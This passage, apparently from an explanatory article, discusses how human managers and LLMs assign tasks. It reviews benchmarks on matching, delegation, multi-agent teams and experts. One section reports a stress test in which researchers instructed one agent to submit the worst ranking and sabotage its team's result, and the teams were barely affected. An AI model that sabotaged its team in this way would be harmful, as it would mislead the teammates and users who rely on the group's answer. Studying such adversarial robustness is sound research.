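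The high-flyers also did not assign people the way participants in the Assignment Game do. Workers at this firm usually apply for internal jobs themselves, while managers coach them, recommend them for other jobs and defend those recommendations in meetings with colleagues. High-flyers spent 19% more time in one-to-one meetings with their staff, and their workers were more likely to try short projects outside their own teams. Their effect was larger where there were more kinds of job to choose from, where they shared an office with the worker, and among younger workers, who were still finding out what they were good at. These findings fit a process in which the manager and the worker discover together what the worker can do.

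This kind of assignment can also reduce the output of the manager's own team. Suppose each task in the three-worker example belongs to a different manager. The firm as a whole does best with A on task 3, but A produces 9 on task 1, so if the manager of task 1 is judged only on the team's current output, that manager has a reason not to recommend A for the other job. The firm that Minni studied tries to counter this by also judging managers on how well they develop people. In the Assignment Game, one person controls all the tasks and scores points for the total, so this conflict never comes up.

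### How much of the difference is due to assignment?

Minni attributes most of the gain to better matching, while in the laboratory experiment, monitoring and motivation mattered more than assignment. The two results are compatible because they cover very different lengths of time. The laboratory teams worked together for about 15 minutes, which is long enough for a manager to encourage people and notice delays, but not to help anyone find a new career. Minni looked at what remained after several years, when the effects of encouragement and supervision would mostly have disappeared. High-flyers may well have motivated their teams too while in charge.

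The two studies also differ in the range of jobs. The laboratory managers had three kinds of problem and two workers to assign besides themselves. The multinational has almost 1,000 job titles at the lowest office grade alone, so a worker is more likely to start in the wrong job and has more to gain from moving. Good assignment is worth more in workplaces where the best assignment is much better than the one people would end up with anyway.

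Neither study varied the assignments themselves at random, which would be the most direct way to measure how much they contribute to the difference between good and bad managers. Researchers could repeat the laboratory task and have a program assign the workers in half of each manager's teams, while the manager did everything else. If the difference mostly disappeared in those teams, a test of assignment would capture much of what made the good managers good. If it stayed almost as large, assignment would explain little of it.

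## How well do AI systems assign tasks, with skills known or hidden?

Researchers have tested LLMs on assignment problems where the model is given all the figures, and on problems where it has to learn about the workers as it goes. Most published scores are for models from 2024 and 2025, when scores were already going out of date quickly. On one test with 50 workers, the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 3 to 90 out of 100 in less than nine months. Low scores from that period are therefore poor evidence of what newer models can do.

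### With all the costs in view

Amayuelas and colleagues gave six LLMs complete tables of costs. The models ranged from GPT-4o-mini to a version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). The larger models generally found the optimal assignment more often and gave fewer invalid answers. An answer was invalid if it gave one worker several tasks, left a task without a worker, or claimed a lower cost than the one in the table.

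The conditions of the test may explain some of these mistakes. None of the six models was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The researchers also limited every response to 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, which is too short to list the 720 ways of assigning six workers to six tasks. Sun and colleagues' results with GPT-5.5, a model from 2026, suggest that reasoning removes much of the difficulty, although the decisions in their study were simpler than assigning tasks to a team.

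### Learning who can cook

Amayuelas and colleagues then used a cooking game called CuisineWorld, in which LLM workers fetch ingredients, use pans and blenders, and deliver dishes before the orders expire. In one version, a stronger model acts as planner. It writes a new plan whenever an order arrives, expires or is completed, and the workers read the plan and choose their own actions.

Six workers running on Llama 3.1 70B completed 40 orders when each worked independently and 77 when Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the plans. With those plans, the cost of running the models fell from $26.00 to $15.90. When Claude gave every command itself, the team completed 98 orders, but the cost was $27.10. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of assignment, because a plan from a stronger model may also specify what the workers should do next and in what order.

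Another experiment came closer to a hidden-skill test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet planned for teams of one to three workers, drawn from three models of unequal ability. The researchers either told it how often each worker's actions had succeeded or left it to infer the workers' abilities during the game. Claude struggled to find good allocations without the success rates, and teams completed markedly more orders per dollar when it had them. The gain was largest with weak workers.

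This is thin evidence about what LLMs can discover, because it comes from seven experiments with one planner, released in early 2025. The seven experiments may correspond to the seven different teams that three models can form. If so, three of them used a team with only one member, which left the planner no choice of worker. The experiments also did not record the planner's estimates of worker skill, so the planner may have failed to notice who was weak, or may have noticed and planned badly anyway.

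The information that helped was also much simpler than a skill matrix. A single success rate shows which worker is better overall, but not comparative advantage. In the three-worker example, the average outputs are 7.67 for A, 6 for B and 4 for C. An assigner who knew only these averages would have no reason to put A on task 3.

### Fifty workers with hidden preferences

The scheduling test by Fish and colleagues has more workers and a clearer score. The model gets up to 100 attempts to find a stable matching. It does not know anyone's preferences, but after each attempt it learns about a few randomly chosen blocking pairs (a worker and a task that prefer each other to their current matches).

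The test has three sizes, each with 12 problems. The smallest has 10 workers and reveals one blocking pair per attempt, the middle one has 20 workers and reveals two, and the largest has 50 workers and reveals five. In some problems, all preferences are random. In others, some workers and tasks are more popular than the rest, or every task ranks the workers in the same order.

The score, which depends only on the last attempt, is

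1 − (blocking pairs in the final matching) / (average number in a random matching)

A stable matching therefore scores 1 and a random one scores 0 on average. Here are the scores multiplied by 100, with a simple rule for comparison:

| | 10 workers | 20 workers | 50 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 100.0 | 100.0 | 86.1 |
| Simple repair rule | 100.0 | 98.1 | 76.0 |
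| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0 | 67.4 | 45.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100.0 | 69.4 | 36.3 |
| o4-mini | 93.3 | 19.3 | 19.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 63.5 | 29.9 | 16.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.6 | 25.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-4o | 37.4 | −4.5 | 3.2 |

The repair rule goes back to the computer scientist Donald Knuth. It picks one of the reported blocking pairs at random and puts that worker on that task. Suppose it starts with A3-B1-C2 in the running example, where workers and clients both prefer higher output. If the feedback is that A and task 1's client prefer each other, A and B swap tasks, which gives A1-B3-C2. The only remaining blocking pair is B and task 2. Swapping B and C gives A1-B2-C3, which is stable.

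This rule keeps no record of earlier rounds and does not reason about anyone's preferences, yet with 50 workers it beat six of the eight LLMs. An evaluator who saw only the LLMs' scores might have taken Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 45.7 as a sign of moderate skill. The two best models beat the rule, so they must have used the feedback better.

The repairs also lowered the team's output, from 19 to 18 to 16. On this test's scale, A1-B2-C3 scores 100 although it has the lowest output of all six assignments. The assignment with the highest output scores −33 because it has two blocking pairs, compared with an average of 1.5 for a random assignment. The feedback shows only who prefers whom, not by how much. A model could not work out from it that moving A to task 1 raises A's output by 3 units and lowers the others' by 4. The scheduling test therefore measures how well a model learns from feedback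 when the objective is not the highest output, and a good score does not show that the model understands comparative advantage.

### What the better models did differently

Fish and colleagues measured how often each model repeated a known mistake, using the share of its proposals that contained at least one blocking pair it had already been told about. With 50 workers, this share accounted for 86% of the variation in scores between the eight models (R² = 0.86), and models that repeated mistakes less often tended to score better.

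Part of this link is automatic, because a matching with few blocking pairs has fewer chances to contain an old one. A model that did well for any other reason would therefore also appear to repeat itself less. A stricter measure would check whether a model undoes a repair it has already made when it had a better alternative. Still, a model that keeps proposing pairs already shown to be bad is clearly not using that information.

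The notes that models could write to themselves between attempts suggest another difference. GPT-4.1 wrote about preferences as often as GPT-5 did, in about 74% of its paragraphs, but scored only 10.9 with 50 workers. Its notes tended to mention one or two options, such as a worker preferring one task to another. The notes of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview more often ranked three or more options. Longer rankings help because a worker who cannot have a first choice needs a second or third. The average length of the longest rankings accounted for 81% of the variation in scores. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that this analysis assumes the notes describe the reasoning behind the models' choices.

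No model fully solved a problem with 50 workers, but that does not prove the models lack the ability. Fish and colleagues point out that a known algorithm can find a stable matching from this kind of feedback in polynomial time (the work grows only as a fixed power of the number of workers), even if an adversary picks which blocking pair to reveal. But 100 attempts may not be enough, because the feedback covers at most 495 blocking pairs before the last attempt, while 50 workers and 50 tasks form 2,500 possible pairs. A perfect learner might score 100 or somewhat less, so GPT-5's 90.5 could be closer to the best achievable result than it looks.

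Scores with 50 workers rose by about 50 points per year of release date, quickly approaching whatever the ceiling is. The newest model in the study dates from November 2025. Two models already had perfect scores with 20 workers, so a test of newer models would probably need larger teams or less feedback.

### Revenue or equal pay?

Another test by Fish and colleagues has two conflicting goals, maximizing revenue and paying workers equally. In each of 30 rounds, a model assigns four workers to four tasks of different sizes, and bigger tasks pay the worker more. The workers' productivities are 1, 7, 13 and 19, and the company's revenue from a task is its size multiplied by the worker's productivity. Revenue is highest when the model always gives bigger tasks to more productive workers. Paying everyone equally requires sharing out the big tasks, which lowers revenue by about 30%.

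The model does not know the workers' productivities at first, but after one round it can calculate them by dividing what each worker earned for the company by the size of that worker's task. The results have no random variation to average out, and the model does not need to ask anyone. Greedy choice is also enough to find the best assignment, since output is productivity times task size. A model can therefore do very well here without the abilities that a hidden-skill test should measure.

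Fish and colleagues ran the test with one goal at a time to check whether models could pursue either. The competency score averages the share of the highest possible revenue and the degree of equality in pay. Of 16 models, 15 scored at least 0.90. Two simple rules did about as well. One assigned workers at random for five rounds and then gave bigger tasks to more productive workers, which earned 94.1% of the highest possible revenue. The other gave the biggest tasks to whoever had earned least so far, which scored 97.0% for equality. The paper's appendix describes the first rule for 100 rounds instead of 30, but over 100 rounds it should have earned about 98%, so the reported 94.1% probably comes from the 30-round version.

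These scores look better than they are, because a random assigner would earn about 70% of the highest revenue. Random assignment gives every worker the same amount of work on average, so it earns the same revenue as equal pay. On a scale where random assignment scores 0 and the highest revenue scores 1, the first rule's 94.1% becomes about 0.8. By a rough calculation, random assignment would score about 0.8 for equality, so its overall competency would be near 0.75. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the only model below 0.90, scored 0.71, so it may have done no better than chance.

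This is acceptable for Fish and colleagues' purpose. They wanted to know which goal a model prefers when it has to balance both, so they first had to check that it could pursue each one. A competency score of 0.97 shows that it can, but not that it assigns people well, since a few lines of code could score about the same.

The models' preferences matter more for evaluation. When the instructions named equal pay and revenue as goals but did not say how to weigh them, every model except Gemini 3 Pro Preview leaned towards equal pay. On a scale from 0 (most equal pay) to 1 (highest revenue), GPT-4.1 scored 0.00, Claude 4.5 Opus 0.01 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview 0.69. A tester who looked only at revenue would conclude that GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Opus assigned workers no better than chance, although both could earn far more when revenue was the only goal.

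Some models' choices varied between runs. Each run of Claude 4.1 Opus scored either below 0.4, which leans towards equality, or above 0.8, which clearly favours revenue. An average of these scores would wrongly suggest that the model compromised between the two.

Accuracy and a worker's enjoyment can conflict, just as revenue and pay can. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026), LLMs decide whether to give a task to a human worker, given the difference in accuracy and what the work is like for the person. The experiment repeats the choice with low, medium, high and unspecified stakes. If a model's answer changes with the stakes, a tester who leaves them out cannot tell whether the model misjudged accuracy or chose to let someone do work they enjoy.

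### Do LLMs explore enough?

An assigner who settles too early on a decent arrangement can miss a better worker. In 2024, Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested LLMs on the multi-armed bandit problem, which involves choosing repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts, and found that the models of that time tended to explore too little.

Fish and colleagues found the same tendency in a purchasing test. The model is given a budget and a list of deals on equipment, and must support as many workers as possible. It is not told how effective each product is, and after each attempt it is told only the total number of workers supported. This resembles an assignment problem in which the manager sees the team's total but not each person's output. Only the best of 100 attempts counts, so trying something new never lowers the score.

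Even so, some models kept submitting plans they had already tried. With 12 products, only 27% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's plans were new, although it had been told that exploring all the options thoroughly was critical. Fish and colleagues wondered whether the model misunderstood the rules, so they told it that it had 100 attempts and only the best one would count. This did not consistently increase exploration. With 100 products, the share of new plans rose from 35% to 52%, but with 30 products it fell from 46% to 29%.

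Newer reasoning models tried more new plans. At the two harder levels, o4-mini explored more than o3-mini, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview explored more than o4-mini. The earlier finding that models explore too little may therefore no longer apply to the leading models.

However, more exploration did not reliably bring better results. In four of six comparisons across the purchasing and scheduling tests, the link between exploration and score was modest and could have been due to chance. This is probably because a new plan can reveal little. In the three-worker example with hidden names, moving all three workers after a total of 18 revealed more than swapping two, although both assignments count as new. A better measure would compare how much the model learned from its choice with how much it could have learned from the most informative one.

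The purchasing test also allows calculation to be examined separately. The prices and budget are known, so a model that overspends or leaves money unused has miscalculated. The four reasoning models made these errors less often than the other four models. Among the reasoning models, differences in learning probably matter more. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which reached 99.6% of the best possible result with 100 products, often swapped many units of one product for many of another. GPT-5 usually made small adjustments and reached 75.6%.

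In a real team, skills also change as people learn, get tired or lose interest. None of these assignment tests includes such changes, but in a pricing test by Fish and colleagues, the most profitable price drifts or moves in cycles. With one product to price, Gemini 3 Pro Preview followed the changes closely in 10 of 12 problems, while GPT-5 adapted far less well. A model that learns a fixed set of skills well may therefore be slow to notice when those skills change.

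None of this shows how well LLMs explore when every round counts toward the score. Under that scoring, a model that tried 80 new assignments in 100 rounds might learn a great deal and still score lower than one that settled early on a good assignment.

A leader can also learn what workers can do from what they say, without trying them out. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026) describes a task in which two LLM workers give information and proposals to an LLM leader, who alone decides when to end the negotiation. The score is the sum of each worker's efficiency on the tasks they receive, so the leader's result depends on getting useful information from the workers. A program can calculate the score without a judge.

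### Models that learn to delegate

A model may fail to use other workers because nobody has trained it to. Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *SearchSwarm*, which deals with online research. A main model breaks up a difficult question and can send parts of it to subagents, which search the web and report back. The researchers began with Tongyi DeepResearch, a small model that already did research well alone. They gave it a tool for calling subagents and detailed instructions that encouraged it to delegate, but it never used the tool.

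They then trained it on examples in which a model had delegated and reached the right answer. In these examples, the main model sent the subagent a question and explained why it mattered, what was already known and which approaches had failed. Lan and colleagues observe that without such briefings, subagents tend to search aimlessly or recheck the same facts.

After training, the main model's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, rose from 43.4 to 68.1, and more than 70% of its tool calls went to subagents. Some of this gain came without delegation. On a sample of 200 questions with the subagents switched off, the trained model scored 52.0, compared with 43.5 for the original. It had apparently become better at breaking up a problem, even when it had to do all the parts itself.

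A larger model, DeepSeek V3.2, needed only better instructions. On the same 200 questions, it scored 47.7 without subagents, 50.0 with the tool alone, and 57.7 with the full instructions. These results suggest that a model that fails to delegate may still be able to do so with better instructions or training. A test of the original Tongyi DeepResearch would have found no delegation, yet fine-tuning on suitable examples was enough to produce it.

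According to Lan and colleagues, the Kimi team trained the main model in its Agent Swarm system by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and kept the subagents unchanged. This helps with measurement, because any improvement in results must come from how the main model uses the subagents.

Delegation in *SearchSwarm* overlaps only partly with assignment. The subagents are copies of the main model with empty memories, so they all have the same skills. The main model has to decide what to hand over, how to explain it and whether to trust the answer, but not which subagent should get which part. If A, B and C all had the same row in the skill matrix, all six assignments would produce the same total. To train or test assignment, the developers would need subagents with different strengths.

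In some of the training examples, Lan and colleagues paired a strong main model with weaker subagents, because unreliable reports force the main model to plan more carefully and check more. This may teach a model to be careful with a weak worker, but it still can't assign the task to a better-suited one.

### Leaving the last step to a solver

Developers can combine an LLM with other software to assign tasks. *StaffPro*, for example, uses a separate program for scheduling. Its LLM turns each review, self-assessment or comment from a colleague into a record of who rated whom on which skill, and how highly, and the system estimates the workers' skills from these records. When a new task comes in, the LLM identifies the skills it needs and scores the workers accordingly.

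The scheduling program then looks for the best overall plan in which nobody works too many hours, every task has people in the required roles, and tasks finish on time. *StaffPro* also waits until several tasks have accumulated before it assigns any, which avoids using up a valuable worker on the first task that arrives.

The system can do several things that a solver alone could not. It lets supervisors state their goals in ordinary language and say how important each one is. When no formula captures a goal, the LLM scores how well a proposed assignment meets it. If the system lacks a fact it needs, such as whether someone knows a certain programming language, it can ask the worker directly.

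The solver is only as good as the scores it receives, however. In one of *StaffPro*'s prompts, the LLM looks at a single task and scores all the workers for it. Suppose it did this for the running example by giving the best worker for each task a 10 and scoring the others in proportion, in whole numbers:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| C | 7 | 6 | 2 |

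Each column ranks the workers correctly and is accurate to the nearest whole number. But A3-B1-C2 and A3-B2-C1 now both add up to 25, so the solver could pick either, although one produces 19 units and the other 18. A's score of 10 represents 9 units on task 1 but only 6 on task 3, and the scores no longer reflect that difference. The LLM could avoid this by estimating output in units that are comparable across tasks, which is harder than identifying the best worker for each.

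To judge the LLM in a system like this, a tester needs its scores as well as the final plan, because the scheduler may also cause a poor plan. The tester can check for this by giving the scheduler the true skills and running it again.

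## Do teams of AI agents use an expert once they know who it is?

In most of the tests described so far, each worker does a task alone and its output is added directly to the total. In many teams of AI agents, the members instead read each other's answers, discuss them and agree on a joint one. Such a team can know which member is best placed to answer a question and still give a worse answer than that member would have given alone.

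Suppose a team has to estimate a quantity whose true value is 100. One member has good information and says 98, while the other three guess 60. If nobody knows which member is well informed, the team first has to find the expert. If everybody knows and the team still answers 69.5, the average of the four estimates, it has given the expert's estimate far too little weight.

Psychologists call a group's shared knowledge of who knows what its transactive memory. In the three-worker example, the team would have some if B and C both knew to ask A about task 3. A hidden-skill test measures how well a single assigner builds up such knowledge, but not whether the rest of the team acts on it.

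### Naming the expert

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El et al., 2026) separated identifying the expert from using the expert's knowledge. The study gave teams of four LLMs three ranking problems from research on human groups. In NASA Moon Survival and Lost at Sea, the team ranks 15 items by usefulness after a crash landing on the moon or a fire on a yacht. In Student Body President, the team ranks four candidates, and the facts that every member sees point to the wrong ranking. One member, the expert, received information that the others lacked.

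Each member first answered alone. The members then shared their answers, discussed them for four rounds and decided by majority vote. In one condition, the researchers did not mention the expert. In another, they named the expert before the discussion, told the others to adopt that member's ranking unless they could justify a specific change, and warned them not to average the rankings.

The error of a ranking is the sum of the distances between each item's place and its correct place, so an item in third place that belongs in first adds 2. The two steps then give two gaps:

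identification gap = error with the expert hidden − error with the expert named

leveraging gap = error with the expert named − error of the expert alone

| | Expert hidden | Expert named | Expert alone | Identification gap | Leveraging gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon Survival | 25.08 | 25.35 | 14.76 | −0.27 | 10.59 |
| Lost at Sea | 31.83 | 30.59 | 20.00 | 1.24 | 10.59 |
| Student Body President | 6.13 | 4.57 | 2.53 | 1.56 | 2.04 |

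Naming the expert made no real difference on Moon Survival and little on Lost at Sea. It helped more on Student Body President, but the teams still did only slightly better than a random ranking of the four candidates, which has an average error of 5. When they weren't told who the expert was, they did worse than random because the shared facts misled them.

When all four members had the expert's information, teams did about as well as a single expert, with an error of 16.2 on Moon Survival, so discussion itself was not harmful. Teams did worse when informed and uninformed members had to agree. These teams consisted of Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, two small models from 2024, so newer models may behave differently.

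### What happened with stronger models

Pappu and colleagues also tested teams with stronger members, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. They did not give anyone extra information this time. Different models know different things, so the expert on each question was a member who had answered it correctly before the discussion. If nobody had, it was the model with the best overall score. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

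| | Best single member | Team, expert hidden | Team, expert named | At least one member correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (academic knowledge) | 86.5 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 78.0 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 29.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 73.5 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |

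The paper's main result is that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member. The 41.1% is from Humanity's Last Exam, calculated as (47.5 − 28.0) / 47.5. "Best member" means whichever member turned out to be right on each question, which is a hindsight standard like the full-information optimum. The same teams were only 0.5 to 2 points behind the best single model on four benchmarks, and with 100 questions, gaps that small could easily be chance. On MATH-500, they were 10.5 points behind.

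These figures come from teams that did not know who the expert was, although the abstract says that teams fell this far short even when they knew. When the researchers named the expert, the shortfall was between 3.7% and 24.2%, and teams beat their best single member on four of the five benchmarks. The researchers chose the expert by checking the answers, so the name was a strong hint, which makes this result less impressive.

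These results also weaken the paper's conclusion that teams have more trouble using experts than finding them. The ranking problems support that conclusion, but on GPQA Diamond, SimpleQA and MATH-500, teams lost more by failing to identify the expert than by failing to use it. On MATH-500, naming the expert added 12 points and left only 4 more to gain.

### Compromise and sabotage

To find out why the ranking teams ignored their experts, Pappu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro label the turns in which members disagreed. In one Moon Survival discussion, the expert argued against moving a portable heater up the list, because the team would be on the sunlit side of the moon and spacesuits regulate temperature. Another member called these points valid but proposed 8th place as a compromise.

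Teams that made more compromises of this kind fell further behind their expert on Moon Survival (a correlation of 0.55) and Student Body President (0.69). On Lost at Sea, the correlation was 0.18 and could be due to chance. Compromise may not have caused the errors, since teams that disagreed more from the start would have had more to compromise about and might have done worse anyway. The researchers suspect that training models to be agreeable encourages compromise, but they did not test this.

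Larger teams fell further behind the expert than smaller teams did. The voting rule probably explains part of this, because an expert has one vote out of two in the smallest teams and one out of eight in the largest.

The same habit may protect a team from bad advice. In separate runs without an expert, the researchers gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to spoil the team's result. The teams did only slightly worse than usual, although there were just three runs per condition.

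Telling a team to follow its expert is therefore risky, because the supposed expert could be a saboteur. On Moon Survival, copying a real expert would give an error of about 15, compared with about 25 after a discussion. Copying a saboteur could give an error of 112, the worst possible for a ranking of 15 items. If discussion still kept the error at about 25 with such a saboteur, copying would have a lower expected error only if the chance of having picked a saboteur was below about 11%.

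Pappu and colleagues say that human teams, by contrast, reliably match an expert's performance once they know who the expert is. They cite experiments by Bonner, Baumann and Dalal (2002) and by Yetton and Bottger (1982 and 1983), but they did not test human teams. For a direct comparison, human teams would need to go through the same four rounds and the same vote.

Teams of people also have trouble when useful facts are scattered among their members, as in the hidden-profile puzzles that Weidmann, Xu and Deming gave to human leaders. Pappu and colleagues mention a benchmark of 65 such tasks by Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), on which leading models failed to combine scattered facts, in much the same way that people fail.

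### When does a leader improve a discussion?

A leader could try to keep a team from settling on a poor answer too early. *Leadership as Coordination Control* (Kwak, 2026) tested this with teams of three copies of the same model. The members answered independently, and then a fixed set of rules, acting as the leader, decided when to accept an answer, ask for a revision or reopen the discussion. The rules did not divide up the work among the members.

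Kwak compared each team's final answers with a simple vote on the first answers:

gain = (share of votes that were wrong × share of those repaired) − (share of votes that were right × share of those spoiled)

The most successful rules required another round of exploration if the three answers differed. With Llama 4 Scout on questions about social norms, the first vote was wrong 57.3% of the time. The rules corrected 28.5% of the wrong votes but changed about 18% of the right ones to wrong answers, which raised accuracy by nearly 9 percentage points overall (0.573 × 0.285 − 0.427 × 0.18 = 0.086). They also beat leaderless discussion by 8 points.

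The main experiment combined three models with four kinds of task, and this was the only one of the 12 combinations where a leader clearly beat leaderless discussion. In the other 11, the first vote was usually right, the model could not find a better answer, or the team found one without a leader. On hard maths problems, leaderless teams of Gemma 4 models scored 94.4%, while teams under the same rules scored 85.6%.

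Giving the leader more freedom did not help. Kwak also tried an LLM coordinator that could send the team any message. With Gemma 4, the final answers were 5.7 to 8.3 points less accurate than the first vote on all four kinds of task. An evaluator should therefore compare a team that has a leader with the same team working without one, because a good final result may not be due to the leader.

### Should workers claim tasks or receive them?

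A leader can assign tasks or let workers choose their own. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) predict that one slow worker can delay everyone if the leader fixes the assignments, and that workers who choose for themselves send more messages and are more likely to interfere with each other's work.

Their experiment with pre-assigned programming tasks also shows that assignment can achieve less when more of the work has to be done in sequence. The teams gained most on highly parallel work and almost nothing on highly sequential work. If a share p of the work can be done in parallel, s equally fast workers can finish it at most 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast as one. Five workers can be up to 3.6 times as fast as one if 90% of the work is parallel, but only 1.2 times as fast if 20% is.

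*Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues, 2026) tested a mixed arrangement called LATTE. A lead agent lists the tasks and marks which ones must wait for others. Idle workers can claim any task that is ready and add new tasks they discover. The lead can also assign tasks and take back stalled ones.

Teams of five analysed data, fixed bugs and extended a software library. All members of a team were copies of either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.2. Averaged over the three jobs, the results were as follows:

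| | Accuracy | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| LATTE | 80% | 148,000 |
| Leader assigns all tasks | 70% | 379,000 |
| Equal peers without a leader | 74% | 419,000 |
| Plan and assignment fixed at the start | 58% | 297,000 |
| Fixed job roles (MetaGPT) | 34% | 397,000 |

LATTE's advantage in accuracy over equal peers could be due to chance, but it used far fewer tokens. Its workers overwrote each other's work about 4 times per run, compared with 23 times under a leader who assigned everything and 35 times among peers. When the required functions were known from the start, as in the library job, a fixed plan was just as accurate as LATTE.

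The LATTE experiment shows how much can go wrong after a perfect assignment. All the workers in a team were copies of one model, so it should have made no difference who did which task. The teams still differed greatly because of stalled work, overwritten files and unforeseen tasks, none of which appear in a skill matrix. The experiment is not a clean comparison of claiming and assigning, because LATTE teams also had the shared list and a lead who could assign tasks.

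### Able agents that coordinate badly

A skill matrix can also mislead if it records only what agents achieve individually. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 LLMs in a survival game called ALEM, with each team made up of three copies of one model. The agents earn base rewards for ordinary progress and coordination rewards for joint work, such as striking the same target simultaneously or completing a teammate's unfinished task before time runs out.

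On the hardest setting, the models earned these shares of the available rewards:

| | Base reward | Coordination reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9% | 9.5% |

If a tester built a skill matrix from the base rewards, GPT-5.4 would score twice as high as Gemma 4 26B, although Gemma coordinated much better. Three of the researchers also played one session as a team in this setting and earned 24.4% of the base reward and 18.9% of the coordination reward.

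Much of the difference seems to come from what the agents tell each other. Without communication, Gemini 3.1 Pro's coordination reward fell from 17.5% to 5.3%, while its base reward fell only from 13.8% to 11.6%. Gemini assigned an action to a teammate in 41% of sampled messages and coordinated timing in 36%, compared with 31% and 22% for the larger Gemma 4 31B, which earned half as much coordination reward.

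Tessera and colleagues also put different models on the same team. All six mixed teams earned less coordination reward than their models averaged in single-model teams. Which model played which role also seemed to matter. A team of Gemini and two Gemma models scored 5.0% with Gemini as the warrior, and 8.6% after all three switched roles and Gemini became the miner. These models averaged 11.9% in single-model teams, so the better assignment made up only about half of the shortfall. The researchers tried just two of the six possible assignments, with ten runs each, so another might have scored higher.

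### Would authority to assign solve the problem?

Suppose a leader in the three-worker example chooses the optimum, A3-B1-C2. A test that scores only the assignment gives the leader a normalised score of 1. But suppose the workers then discuss every task, and each result is only as good as the average of what the three would have produced alone. Task 1 yields (9 + 8 + 6) / 3 = 7.67, task 2 yields 6.33 and task 3 yields 3.67, for a total of 17.67. This equals the average for random assignment, so the team's output has a normalised score of 0.

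The leader's choice would make no difference in this case, because all three workers would influence every task equally. Real teams may lose less. The teams Pappu and colleagues tested matched or beat their members' average, though they fell short of the expert. A tester can run the same assignment once with the workers on their own and once with discussion, and record the difference as execution loss.

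A leader with authority could avoid the loss by giving the task to the expert and accepting the expert's answer as final. This closes the leveraging gap completely if one member can do the task alone. Nobody had this authority in the experiments by Pappu and colleagues, where the researchers recommended an expert but every member still had a vote. Even when the researchers told the other members that copying the expert's Moon Survival ranking was the safest strategy, the team's error was 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert alone.

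Authority is less useful when no member knows enough to do the task alone. In another version of Moon Survival, each of the four members had information about different items, and the researchers told the team who knew about which. The teams' average error was 29.4, compared with 15.9 for a single agent with all the information. Someone has to collect what each member knows and give it the right weight, so a leader cannot solve this by handing the ranking to one member. An LLM leader might compromise when doing this, just as the members did.

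The leader still has to identify the expert, and a leader who overrules the group loses the protection the group provides against a saboteur. A direct test of this judgement could let the AI decide whose answer counts, vary how reliable the apparent expert is, and record when the AI follows the expert and when it calls a vote.

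## What happens when effort depends on the assignment?

A skill matrix lists what workers can produce, and a tester who calculates the optimum from it assumes that they will produce that much. In the running example, the optimum gives A, the best worker at everything, the task on which A produces least. If A resents this and works at 70%, A's output on task 3 falls from 6 to 4.2, and the team's total falls from 19 to 17.2. A1-B3-C2, which produces 18, is then better. The original optimum remains the best assignment only if A works at more than about 83% of full effort.

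An assigner who knows A well might therefore choose A1-B3-C2. A marker who uses the original matrix would give that assigner a normalised score of 0.25, but would give a score of 1 to an assigner whose team produced less. Recording the missing 1.8 units as execution loss does not solve the problem, because an assigner could have foreseen A's reaction.

### When effort fits into the matrix

If a worker's effort depends only on the worker's own task, the tester can multiply each output by the corresponding effort. A's entry for task 3 becomes 4.2, and the Hungarian algorithm works as before. A1-B3-C2 and A2-B3-C1 now tie for best at 18. The assigner doesn't need to separate skill from effort, because the best assignment is the same whichever one limits A's output to 4.2.

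The best assignment also depends on whether the other workers dislike the task. If all three workers give only 70% effort on task 3, A1-B3-C2 drops to 16.8, and A3-B1-C2 is the best assignment again with 17.2.

The matrix can't represent effort that depends on what colleagues are doing. For example, A might normally work hard on task 3 but give it only 70% effort if B, a rival, gets task 1. A then produces 4.2 in A3-B1-C2 and 6 in A3-B2-C1, and one cell can't hold both figures. Changing other cells doesn't help, because under any matrix the two sets of three assignments shown earlier must have the same sum, and here the sums are 51.2 and 53. The tester has to add a penalty for combining A on task 3 with B on task 1, which makes this a quadratic assignment problem.

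If effort depends on pay, each matrix is valid for only one pay scheme. Suppose a bonus costing the equivalent of 0.5 units restores A's full effort. The team then produces 19 units, or 18.5 after subtracting the bonus, which is more than 18. The assigner now has to choose pay as well as tasks, and the objective has to include the cost of pay.

Effort can also depend on how the assigner made the choice. A may work hard on task 3 after volunteering for it, but not after being ordered to do it. The assignment is the same in both cases, so even a complete list of assignments and their totals would not show the difference.

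### When good work earns a better task

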